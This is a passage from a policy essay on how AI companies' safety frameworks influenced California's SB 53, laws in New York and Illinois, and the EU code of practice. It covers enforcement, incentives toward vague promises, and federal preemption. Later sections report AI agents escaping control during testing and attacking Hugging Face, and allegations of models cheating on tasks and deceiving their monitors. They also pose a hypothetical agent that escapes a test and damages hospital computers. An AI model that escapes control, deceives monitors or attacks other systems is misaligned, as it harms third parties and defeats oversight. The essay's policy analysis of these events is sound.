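| Publication | Voluntary | Full text to the AI Office, summary for the public where needed | Required, with redactions | Required, with redactions | Required |
| Stopping | Often promised, on the company's own terms | Company proceeds only if it judges the risk acceptable | No duty | No duty | No duty |

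The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires a large developer to write a framework, publish it, implement it and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects:

1. the use of national and international standards and of best practices in the industry
2. thresholds for abilities that could lead to a catastrophe
3. safeguards, chosen in light of tests against those thresholds
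4. a review of the tests and safeguards before the company releases a model or uses it extensively itself
5. assessment by outsiders
6. updates to the framework
7. security for the weights of unreleased models
8. critical safety incidents
9. internal governance
10. risks from internal use, including a model that gets around its overseers

Most items on this list resemble parts of Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks. The statute even mentions that thresholds may have several tiers, as Anthropic's safety levels do.

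The law lets each company decide what its framework says. Suppose one developer sets its biology threshold at a model that can coach a novice through making a known weapon, and another sets it at a model that can design a new pathogen by itself. Both comply if they publish those thresholds and act on them. Scholars call this management-based regulation, in which firms must write and follow their own risk plans but the state sets no fixed technical standard. The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois act to federal securities law because the act makes companies disclose what they do and leaves the public to judge whether that is good enough.

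SB 53 applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers below the revenue threshold need no framework, but they must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date and intended uses. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted only three models above the computing threshold in May 2026, all from OpenAI or xAI. The law probably covers more developers, since Anthropic has published a framework to comply with it. Developers know their own computing totals better than outsiders do, and the law counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training.

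### What the laws left out

Most of the companies in METR's count had described the conditions under which they would stop developing a model, but SB 53 does not require frameworks to cover this. If a company promises in its framework to pause, it must keep that promise for as long as the promise stays in the framework. The statute also does not forbid anyone to release a model, however dangerous.

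SB 53 doesn't set a required level of safety either. Its definition of catastrophic risk determines which dangers a framework must cover, but not how likely a catastrophe can be before the developer must act.

The European code comes closest to a duty to stop. Its signatories have to decide what level of risk they will accept, justify the choice, and go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to satisfy the code, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels unless further safeguards bring them down. OpenAI decides what is acceptable, considering advice from its internal Safety Advisory Group and, where available, outside experts. So even under the code, the regulator does not start with a numerical risk limit that every company has to meet.

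### What the laws added

Under SB 53, a large developer can no longer change its framework without explanation, as xAI and Google DeepMind did in 2025. It must publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification, and review the framework at least once a year. The justification does not have to satisfy anyone, and the law permits changes that weaken the framework, but readers can see the company's stated reasons.

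The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. It protects employees who report serious dangers or violations, and requires reports to the state. Company frameworks rarely offered outsiders anything comparable, and a company cannot impose legal penalties on itself for lying.

SB 53 also adds a limit on comparisons with competitors' models. It excludes risks from information that people can already find in much the same form, but only if the source is something other than a foundation model, the kind of general-purpose AI model that runs a chatbot. A developer therefore cannot argue that its model's advice on weapons falls outside the law because a competitor's model gives the same advice. Google DeepMind's and Meta's frameworks both allow such comparisons. Under SB 53, a developer can still include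 a competitor clause in its account of how it chooses safeguards.

Illinois went further on outside review. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the state's act as the first in the United States to require annual independent audits. The audits check compliance, so an auditor could truthfully report that a company had followed a weak framework. The act takes effect in January 2027, but its framework and audit duties begin only in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

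Europe added two kinds of harm that the American laws leave out, large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Its code also covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The AI Act's strictest duties for AI models start at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure, and the AI Office can designate smaller models. By CSIS's count, that brought in about fifteen more models in May 2026.

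### The legal effect of the European code

Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable models have four main duties: to evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. These duties apply to every developer that offers such a model in the EU, whether or not it signs the code. But the Act describes them only in broad terms, and the code supplies the detail.

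Under Article 55 of the Act, a developer may rely on the code to show that it meets its duties until European standards bodies publish a harmonised standard. A developer that follows neither must show the Commission some other adequate means of compliance. Only following a harmonised standard creates a legal presumption of compliance, so following the code makes compliance easier to show but does not guarantee it.

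In California, a large developer must write a framework, but the framework can set almost any level of safety. In Europe, the developer can skip the code's version of a framework but must still evaluate its models and reduce their risks to the Commission's satisfaction. The European duties give a regulator more room to say that a company's own standard is too low.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Before writing SB 53, Senator Scott Wiener proposed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, before training began, developers would have needed a safety protocol, cybersecurity safeguards and the ability to shut the whole system down. The bill would have banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable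 risk of critical harm. Outside auditors would have checked compliance, and a new state board would have issued guidance. Operators of large computing clusters would also have had to assess whether customers meant to train a covered model.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He agreed that California needed safety protocols and shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted rules based more firmly on evidence about what AI systems can do. He also complained that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might be just as dangerous.

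Newsom then asked a group of experts to advise on future rules. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment. Carnegie had published Karnofsky's argument for if-then commitments the same month as the veto. The group's California Report on Frontier AI Policy, published in June 2025, endorsed no particular bill. Under the motto "trust but verify", it recommended that companies disclose how they assess and reduce risk. It also recommended incident reporting, independent evaluation and protection for whistleblowers.

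SB 53 was already a bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster when Senator Scott Wiener announced amendments on 9 July 2025 that added a duty to publish safety protocols. Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* states that the new requirements "codify voluntary agreements made by leading AI developers". It names Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the agreements it links to are the Seoul commitments. It also praises the safety practices of California's developers in general terms, but does not present any one company's framework as the model.

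The Assembly amended the bill again on 5 September to answer its opponents. The committee's list of changes is long:

- Independent audits, due to start in 2030, disappeared.
- The revenue line for a large developer rose from $100 million to $500 million.
- The Attorney General lost the power to adjust which developers the law covers.
- Companies no longer had to publish their risk assessments for models they use internally, and now send the state confidential summaries.
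- Contractors lost their whistleblower protection.
- What the bill had called "safety and security protocols" became "frontier AI frameworks", with simpler disclosure requirements.

The new name is closer to the name of Google DeepMind's document than to anything in SB 1047. That may be a coincidence, but the bill's substance also moved closer to the company frameworks. By the time Newsom signed it on 29 September, the bill required little that a company with a good framework was not already doing.

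### Where the drafters got their ideas

Official accounts of SB 53's origins differ. The Assembly committee says SB 1047, the EU AI Act and the experts' report inspired it. The groups that sponsored the bill, in a letter reproduced in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), call the report the bill's foundation. They say some required parts of a safety protocol mirror the report's recommendations, while others mirror Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard for AI developers. They also say the framework requirement is in line with commitments companies had already made. In the act's findings, the legislature cites the major developers' frameworks as an industry best practice.

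The legislature's finding and Wiener's announcement are good evidence that drafters knew about the frameworks and wanted to make them mandatory. But both were also politically useful. Wiener's last bill had died after fierce industry resistance, so he had good reason to describe the new one as something companies had already agreed to. The sponsors made the same argument when they told legislators that the bill required little compared with what large developers were doing voluntarily.

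The threshold of 10^26 operations comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, not from a company framework. The expert group recommended incident reports and whistleblower protection, which are also familiar from other industries. Capability thresholds are more distinctive, and they probably came into SB 53 from companies, either directly or by way of Seoul. Company frameworks had graded thresholds from 2023 onwards, and the Seoul signatories also promised to set thresholds. SB 1047, as the Assembly committee describes it, had no graded thresholds and would have required developers to assess whether a model could cause critical harm.

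If a provision came from the Seoul commitments, the companies' contribution is harder to isolate, because governments negotiated those commitments with the developers, several of which had already published frameworks or were about to. A drafter who copied from the commitments in 2025 may have been copying Anthropic and METR indirectly without knowing it. Wiener introduced SB 1047 in early 2024, when Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks already existed, so a resemblance between SB 53 and SB 1047 doesn't show that the idea began in the legislature.

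Older risk-management standards explain some of what is left. Firms that followed them already identified risks, analysed them, decided which were tolerable and treated the rest. The European code is closer to that sequence than to the if-then form that Karnofsky and METR proposed. OpenAI cites two such standards, ISO 42001 and the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, alongside METR's proposal for Responsible Scaling Policies. Without help from AI companies, legislators could have thought of requiring developers to write a risk plan and follow it, but they would have been less likely to think of protecting model weights or tying safeguards to what a model can do.

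The people involved also overlapped. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who had publicly backed SB 1047, later chaired the group that drafted the European code's measures for reducing technical risk. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was a vice-chair of the code's transparency group and a co-author of the California report. CSIS adds that many of the same advocacy groups and nearly all of the same companies commented on the American bills and the European code. It calls the result coevolution, which it thinks explains the similarities better than the theory that Europe exported its rules. Advice from the same people and groups could make the California and European texts similar even if neither set of drafters read the other's work.

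### Did companies supply the text or limit it?

Lobbying is a less flattering explanation for the resemblance between the laws and the frameworks. Legislators may have started with more demanding ideas and removed whatever companies resisted until only existing practice remained. The drafting history fits this explanation well. None of the newer state bills that CSIS examined included SB 1047's shutdown requirement. New York's legislators included third-party evaluation in the first version of the RAISE Act but removed it after fierce opposition. California's legislators added it to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it by September.

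SB 53 also departed from the experts' advice. They emphasised independent evaluation in their report, but the Assembly cut it from the bill. They also warned against using a developer's size to decide whether the law covers it, because small firms can build dangerous models, but the Assembly responded to opponents by raising the revenue threshold. Following the report on either point would have made the law broader or stronger.

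But lobbying does not explain everything. The California Chamber of Commerce and two other trade groups still wanted changes after the September amendments. They objected to the quarterly risk summaries, the new whistleblower rules and the size of the fines, all of which became law. They also criticized the focus on large developers.

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it asked for more detail about tests and safeguards, and for regulators to have the power to update the rules (Anthropic, 2025). The law therefore requires less than at least one company with a framework publicly supported, probably because the bill also had to get past companies and trade groups that wanted weaker requirements.

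Company frameworks could have influenced SB 53 even if its drafters never read one. Supporters could answer the charge that the bill was unworkable by pointing to companies that already did most of what it required. The frameworks also gave Anthropic a reason to support the bill, because complying would require little new work from Anthropic while the law would bind competitors that might otherwise cut back. Without those examples, opponents might have found it easier to weaken the bill, and legislators might have passed only the whistleblower provisions. This seems a stronger argument for influence than any similarity of wording, though it depends on a judgement about what would have passed without the frameworks.

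The same examples may also have limited what the laws required. When supporters defended a duty on the grounds that responsible companies already performed it, duties that no company performed became harder to defend. CSIS observes that the most far-reaching state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. The limit was not absolute, since Illinois required an annual audit, which hardly any company had promised.

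### How one state's text spread to others

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill requiring developers to write a safety framework, a month before Wiener added such a requirement to SB 53. The two states therefore seem to have adopted the requirement independently, though both may have drawn it from SB 1047. New York then moved closer to California on the details. The first version of its bill covered models based on training cost and included smaller ones made by distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a larger one. The final version replaced both criteria with California's combination of computing power and revenue. It also lowered the death threshold for a catastrophe from 100 to 50, as California had, and added loss of control to the list of risks.

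Illinois borrowed more openly. The Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) says that legislators modelled the act on the laws in California and New York. The definition of catastrophic risk in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats California's almost word for word. Newsom had called SB 53 a blueprint for other states in his signing statement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

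Counting the California, New York and Illinois laws as three separate successes for company frameworks would therefore exaggerate the frameworks' influence. Illinois had a finished statute to copy, and might have passed much the same act even if its drafters had never heard of Anthropic's policy. The frameworks influenced the Illinois act mostly through California's law.

### What the companies claim

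Anthropic has claimed credit in Europe as well as California. When it announced in July 2025 that it intended to sign the Code of Practice, it wrote that the code's required frameworks "build upon Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy". It cited no statement by the code's drafters. The claim is plausible, because the code calls for tiers of risk and for safeguards that get stronger as models advance. CSIS also cites a 2025 study by Oxford researchers that found a great deal of alignment between the code's measures and several companies' public frameworks. But that study compared texts, so it cannot show who influenced whom.

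Other parts of the code have no obvious origin in company policies. The companies objected to its requirement for outside evaluation, which they said went beyond the AI Act. Their objections suggest that the code did more than record what they already did. Bengio defended the requirement, saying that companies should not "grade their own homework". The final version lets a developer skip outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already considered safe enough, or if the developer cannot find qualified evaluators.

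METR tried to combine the two traditions in its *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a model document for an imaginary developer. It draws mainly on the code and secondarily on METR's catalogue of company policies. METR had based an earlier version on the code's third draft. So by August 2025 METR, which first proposed these policies, was using a government-sponsored text as the main guide to writing one.

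Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, argues in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) that states can create a national standard by passing laws that mirror one another. He lists independent audits among the elements on which California, New York and Illinois have aligned, although only Illinois requires them. He also warns states against adding much beyond the shared elements. OpenAI has an interest in this argument, because a developer that operates everywhere would rather comply with one set of rules. OpenAI's blueprint for federal legislation, published in June 2026, would build on the same three laws, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

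Karnofsky claims less for the laws, and has conceded that no law close to passing required specific, ambitious safeguards. California passed SB 53 only a year after he had set out his timetable for turning voluntary practice into regulation. This was sooner than he had expected, and there were not yet mature standards to put in the law. That may be why SB 53 requires companies to describe how they use industry best practices without specifying what those practices are.

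### Companies now write frameworks to fit the laws

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document for SB 53, on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before the law took effect. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that no other major AI company had yet explained how it would comply. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control, and defines tiers of ability for each. Anthropic says much of it grew out of practices the company had followed for years. Anthropic will use the framework to comply with SB 53 and other regulations, while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and may go beyond the law or differ from it.

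OpenAI made the same division in May 2026. Its announcement, OpenAI (2026), describes the older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the new Frontier Governance Framework as a document for specific legal duties. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the new framework as expressly designed for the laws of California, New York and Illinois. OpenAI's introduction gives California's act and the European code as examples of the laws the framework is meant to satisfy, but doesn't mention New York or Illinois. OpenAI published the framework on the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, which may explain the law firm's reading. A document that satisfies California's law should also meet most of the requirements in states that copied it.

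The laws changed what OpenAI writes about. Its new framework uses California's figures for deaths and damage to define severe harm. It also has a section, required by the European code, on harmful manipulation, such as using models to interfere in elections. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory, sets no tiers for it, and expects monitoring after release to work better than tests beforehand. A law made the company address a danger for which it had no developed method, so governments have also influenced companies' frameworks.

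OpenAI's first framework, the 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, acknowledged other organisations for publishing Responsible Scaling Policies and encouraged the rest of the industry to adopt similar approaches. Legislators then cited the industry's practice as a reason to require frameworks, and OpenAI wrote a new one in 2026 to comply. Someone who compared only the 2026 framework with SB 53 would find them strikingly similar and might conclude that the company had inspired the law. To test whether frameworks influenced a law, an analyst has to use versions that companies published before drafting began.

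Keeping two documents also limits what the law can enforce. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its published framework, which for Anthropic means the compliance document. Anthropic would probably not violate that requirement by openly breaking a promise that appears only in its voluntary policy. If it broke the promise while claiming to keep it, it could still violate the ban on misleading statements, because the ban covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk.

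When Anthropic published its compliance document, it argued that SB 53 would stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as models became more capable or competition grew. Two months later, Anthropic dropped the implied commitment to pause from its voluntary policy. It did so openly, with a long published explanation, and SB 53, which was already in force, did not prevent the change. If the commitment had been in the compliance document, the law would have required Anthropic to publish a justification within 30 days, but Anthropic could still have dropped it.

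## Do laws modelled on frameworks reduce risk or displace stricter ones?

SB 53 lets a large developer write its own safety rules and then punishes it for breaking them. Whether this lowers risk depends on how likely punishment is, and on what rules companies write once they expect it. It also depends on what California would have done otherwise, because a weak law can do harm if it displaces a stronger one.

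### How a promise gains legal force

Under SB 53, California's Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious it is. This is small for the developers that the law covers in full. They have more than $500 million in annual revenue, so one violation would cost them less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. According to Latham & Watkins, whistleblowers can also sue a company that violates their rights and recover their legal costs.

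Illinois allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to National Law Review. Only the state's Attorney General can sue. The ban on false statements starts in January 2027, a year before the framework and audit duties. Auditors will give their full reports to the Attorney General and the state's emergency agency, and the public will see a redacted summary. Unlike California's Attorney General, Illinois's will therefore start with some evidence about whether a company kept its promises.

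Consumer law can also apply to a framework, even without an AI statute. The Federal Trade Commission acts against companies that deceive consumers, so it could pursue a developer that falsely claimed outsiders test every model before release. But the claim has to be specific enough to be false, and the company could reply that hardly any customers read its framework.

Negligence law depends less on what the company promised. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that voluntary AI standards already carry some legal weight, because American courts consider standards and customs when deciding whether somebody took reasonable care. But following custom does not always protect a defendant. In a 1932 case, a court found a breach of the duty of care because a tugboat had no working radio receiver. Tugboats commonly lacked one at the time, but a receiver cost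 little compared with the cargo lost because the tugboat didn't have one.

Suppose an AI agent escapes during a test and damages a hospital's computers. The developer's framework didn't mention human approval for internet access, but a rival's framework required it. The hospital could use the rival's framework to show that the safeguard was known and practical. It could also use the developer's own framework to show that the developer had foreseen such an accident. A developer that had followed a detailed framework could defend itself with its records.

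A negligence claim usually can't be brought until somebody has been hurt, and after a catastrophe the developer might not be able to pay. Kierans and colleagues point to nuclear power, where Congress capped operators' liability in 1957. The cap limits what victims can recover from an operator, however much damage an accident causes.

SB 53 defines which catastrophes a framework must address but not how safe a model has to be, so a court would have to take its standard of care from somewhere else. Brookings, a think tank in Washington, therefore seems to overstate the law's effect when it describes the standard for catastrophic risk as a duty of care that courts can evaluate.

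### Why a vague framework is safer to publish

Suppose a company promises to test its best model every three months and has a 20 percent chance of missing a deadline in any year. If the Attorney General would discover and prove one missed deadline in ten, and the fine were the full $1 million, the promise would cost the company an expected $20,000 a year. A promise to test "regularly" would cost it almost nothing. The real difference would be smaller, because a short delay is unlikely to bring the maximum fine, but the company's lawyers would still have no legal reason to accept even a small risk that vaguer wording avoids.

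Audits widen the gap in expected cost between a specific promise and a vague one. If an auditor caught nine missed deadlines in ten, the specific promise would cost an expected $180,000 a year, while the vague one would still cost almost nothing. The Illinois audits check whether companies comply with their own frameworks, so they could lead companies to keep more of their promises but also make them more reluctant to promise anything.

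Penalties can also discourage companies from disclosing their lapses. In 2024 Anthropic volunteered that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late. If the deadline had been in a framework that SB 53 enforces, the same disclosure could have been an admission of a violation. A company that says nothing also takes a risk, because the law bans misleading statements, but outsiders may never learn of a three-day delay.

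Some pressures discourage vague frameworks. SB 53 requires a framework to describe the company's approach to ten subjects, and officials could decide that merely saying the company tests regularly doesn't describe an approach. According to a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and others, one of the choices California makes as it puts the law into effect is how detailed frameworks should be. Negligence law also gives a company less reason to be vague, because a court can consider what a careful developer would have done even if the company promised nothing.

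### Did frameworks become vaguer after January 2026?

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, but the clearest cases of companies loosening their frameworks came earlier. xAI removed its specific thresholds in August 2025, a month after Senator Wiener added safety protocols to the bill. Google DeepMind made its framework less precise in September, the month Governor Newsom signed the bill. Both companies may have been preparing for the law, but neither explained its changes, and each may have had other reasons.

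As the law took effect, Anthropic and then OpenAI began keeping their legal and voluntary commitments in separate documents. A company can then state ambitious aims in the voluntary document and risk fines only for breaking the legal one. This separation fits the theory that penalties discourage companies from making firm promises. Anthropic's loosening of its voluntary policy in February also fits, but Anthropic gave different reasons for that change.

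Anthropic's compliance document defines tiers of ability and OpenAI's uses exact figures for severe harm, so the documents are not uniformly vague. Nobody seems to have scored the versions from before and after January 2026 against the same criteria, so it is unknown whether frameworks have become vaguer overall.

### The first alleged violation

The first public test of SB 53 depended on ambiguous wording. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as its first with "high" cyber risk. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for extra safeguards at that risk level against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without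 these safeguards.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. Its tests had not found that ability in the model, although it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on proxies. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had topped benchmarks for working autonomously. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, thought the framework's original wording was clear.

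The dispute shows how ambiguity in a framework can help a company once a law applies. It does not show that SB 53 made the framework vague, because OpenAI wrote that framework before the law existed. If the Attorney General accepts OpenAI's reading, other companies will learn that they can decide what a promise means in the same week they release the model. A stricter reading would push them to amend their frameworks before release, as the law allows.

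The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. By mid-November 2026 there was no public sign that California had penalised anyone under SB 53. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the law requires so little. A company only has to adopt a plan of its choice, follow it or openly change it, and tell the truth about it.

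### California sues under older laws

The Hugging Face attack in July 2026 was much more serious, and SB 53 did not cover it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports, citing Politico, that the attack fell outside the state's rules on disclosure and enforcement. California used other laws instead. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September, subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of that month, and sued on 16 November.

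The suit claims that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and that its testing is a public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The fraud allegation resembles the FTC route. Bonta says OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive because it was developing models that cheated on tasks and tried to deceive their monitors, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If a court agrees, a company's public statements about safety could expose it to liability even when no AI law applies, which would strengthen the incentive to say less.

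The state also argues that OpenAI should have seen the attack coming, alleging in its complaint that the company tested "models it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). A company that tests for dangerous abilities creates evidence of what it knew. This gives it a reason to act on bad results, but a cautious lawyer could also advise it to run fewer tests or write shorter reports. Laws that require testing make that advice harder to follow.

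OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. It cites the technical reports it has published and the safeguards it has added since July. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The penalties under the older law are even smaller than SB 53's, at $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 of these incidents as one violation each, the two defendants would owe a total of $400,000. A court could count violations differently and reach a much larger total. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits and a judge to order changes in how it works. An order to test models more safely could reduce risk directly, which a $400,000 fine probably would not do.

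The case also shows how much an investigator depends on the company. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) reports that Bonta's office had planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" for this kind of work. Specialists can ask better questions, but they still need the company's records.

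California sued OpenAI despite having an economic reason to go easy on AI companies. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a report that the state attracted $366 billion in AI venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. The state had unusual leverage over OpenAI because Attorney General Bonta had reviewed the company's restructuring in 2025 to protect its charitable assets. In California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), he said he had secured concessions that safety would be prioritised. The state lacks this leverage over most developers because they were never charities.

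Other authorities have also opened inquiries. Adevărul's *Procurorul General al Californiei deschide o nouă anchetă după scandalul AI-urilor*, a Romanian report that cites Reuters, describes an FTC investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories, which it calls the first formal American enforcement inquiry into the dangers of autonomous agents. Iowa's Attorney General leads a group of 15 states that has questioned OpenAI about Hugging Face. All of these inquiries began after an accident, and none is known to be based on a company's violation of its framework.

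### What the first year has produced

There is no public case of SB 53 stopping a dangerous model or forcing a company to add a safeguard, though the confidential reports to the state might contain one. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three state laws as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Such laws lower risk mainly when someone uses the information disclosed under them.

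The Carnegie report's main argument for SB 53 is that it produces evidence. The report calls the law a critical first step but says it should not be the last. It recommends that California build up independent evaluation, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that automate AI research. Incident reporting fell short in July, when SB 53 did not require a report of an attack by about 700 agents on another company.

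In August, with only days left in California's legislative session, OpenAI asked the state to fill part of that gap. It proposed that developers monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it. It has since backed the versions in New York and Illinois, which The Next Web describes as stronger. Since OpenAI's proposal, Newsom has signed two bills meant to strengthen safeguards on AI systems and ordered research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

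### Floor or ceiling?

People who favour basing laws on company practice see those laws as a minimum standard. Legislators can pass what the leading companies already do because it is hard to call such a law unworkable. The law then stops those companies from quietly cutting back, binds their rivals, and gives later legislators something to amend. Supporters argue that a stricter bill would not have passed anyway, so the lighter one did not displace it.

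The opposing view is that a law based on company practice can keep stricter laws from passing. Once it exists, a governor can say the problem has been dealt with, and legislators turn to other subjects. Companies will defend the law they helped write against anything stronger. Without the weak law, the next accident might have led to a strict one.

California's record partly supports both views. SB 53 did not displace SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed a year earlier. His stated reasons do not suggest that voluntary frameworks had satisfied him. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee quotes his veto message as saying that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". OpenAI and other large companies had opposed the bill for a different reason, arguing that it would chill the AI economy. Frameworks may have made the veto easier to defend, but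 there is little direct evidence that they caused it.

The law Newsom signed was weaker than his message had promised. The committee called it much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch". According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the final version has the Department of Technology make recommendations to the Legislature instead of letting the Attorney General update the law's definitions. Each new requirement therefore has to pass another vote, after more lobbying. This makes it easier for companies to keep the law unchanged, though the state must reconsider it every year.

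Illinois is better evidence that such laws set a minimum that later laws can exceed. About nine months after California's law, Illinois added the independent audits that California had dropped. It also gives developers 72 hours to report most critical incidents, compared with 15 days in California. The bill drew support from safety advocates, industry and both parties, which suggests that California's law had not set a limit on what could pass. But those duties do not start until 2028, and a federal law could override them before the first audit report.

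OpenAI's change of position also supports the view that these laws act as a floor, though less strongly than it seems to. The company asked for more regulation after its own agents had attacked Hugging Face and when it expected a national law. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who now leads an institute that works on verification, noted in the Guardian that some companies now asking for rules had been trying less than a year earlier to overturn most state AI laws. These companies may support a modest state law only until they can replace it with a national one they prefer.

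In the summer of 2026, the attacks created pressure that might have led a state with no AI safety law to write a strict one. California already had SB 53, and OpenAI proposed amending it. An amendment is quicker to draft than a new law, but it keeps the old structure, in which companies choose their own level of safety. That summer would have been the best test of the ceiling argument, but nobody can observe what the Legislature would have done with no statute to amend.

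### Federal preemption

Federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws, is the most direct way for a legal minimum to become a maximum. Congress could set a minimum and let states require more, or it could set a single standard and forbid states to exceed it. The Trump administration and its allies have mostly wanted to restrict the states.

| Date | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
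| Summer 2025 | Republican senators propose a moratorium on state AI laws in a budget bill | The Senate rejects it by 99 votes to 1 |
| September 2025 | The Federal Communications Commission suggests that it might override state AI laws | California and 23 other states' attorneys general object |
| Late 2025 | Supporters try to add preemption to the annual defence bill | They withdraw it after public opposition |
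| December 2025 | President Trump orders a task force to challenge state laws and tells officials to explore withholding broadband funds | The state frontier laws remain in force |
| March 2026 | The White House asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard | Congress has not passed one |
| June 2026 | House members publish a draft of the Great American AI Act | A narrower bill follows in July |
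| July 2026 | House members introduce the FRONTIER Act, with a uniform national standard | Pending |

Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth* describes the defeats in Congress, and the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025) describes the objection to the FCC's inquiry.

The pressure may still have affected which laws states passed. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counts 109 state AI laws by 1 July, down from 121 by the same date in 2025. The number of states passing them also fell, from 39 to 29, though ten of the remaining states were still in session. The new laws shifted towards child safety and data centres, which Trump's order had said should be left to the states. Some legislators may have avoided frontier AI because of the order, but Illinois passed its act despite it.

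Supporters of a single standard argue that companies cannot follow fifty different laws. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) says that a patchwork of state laws is costly and confusing and that any federal framework must override it. Commonplace answers that the number of bills exaggerates the problem. It cites an Institute for Family Studies survey, which found that only 33 of the 276 state AI laws enacted from 2023 to 2025 regulated how private businesses develop or use AI. The case for a single standard is weaker still for frontier laws, because the three states have adopted similar texts.

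The federal proposals now borrow from those state laws. Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026) reports that the June draft would make the states' approach to frontier models national while suspending certain state laws on AI development for three years. The FRONTIER Act would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and reports of critical incidents within 24 hours. Its audit clause is closer to Illinois's law than to California's, so Illinois's audit requirement may have raised the standard Congress considers normal.

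But if Congress passes a uniform standard, no state will be able to do for the country what Illinois did. A second federal bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would go beyond frameworks by requiring developers to be able to shut their models down and letting the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. This duty would be similar to the one in California's failed SB 1047. If the FRONTIER Act passed alone and barred states from adding such a duty, it would be the clearest case of a framework law displacing a stricter one.

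### The White House accord

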